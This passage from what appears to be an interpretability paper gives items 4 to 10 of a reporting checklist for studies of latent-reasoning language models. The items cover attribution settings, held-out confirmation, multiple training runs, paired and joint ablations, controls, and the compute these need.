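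4. The output that each measure explains. Mishra found that scoring heads by their effect on the final answer was almost useless when the written reasoning already contained that answer. Pruning with those scores left two models 27.6 and 32.2 points less accurate than pruning with scores from the reasoning text.
5. The settings behind attention and gradient scores: the reading token, layers and heads for attention, and the baseline, number of path steps and treatment of the recurrence for gradients. Even studies that all use integrated gradients differ here. Nikankin and colleagues used five steps from an average token, while Im and colleagues used 16 steps from a baseline of no edits.
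6. The number of problems, the margin on each gap between positions, and the split-half correlation of each ranking. Without these, readers can't distinguish a conflict from noise.
7. A peak confirmed on new problems. One of six positions will always come first, and choosing it because of its high score exaggerates its effect. Huang selected heads on one half of the data and tested them on the other.
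8. More than one training run. The peak may move between runs, and a margin calculated from test problems does not include this variation.
9. Ablations of pairs and of all six positions, because single ablations miss information that several positions share.
10. A control to rule out other explanations, such as pause-as-thought for claims about the recurrence or an untrained model for claims about attention.

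The ablations in this list require little computation. With two replacement values, each problem takes 45 short runs, including the normal run and all the single, paired and joint ablations. That comes to about 59,000 runs for the GSM8K test set. The extra training runs would require the most computation.
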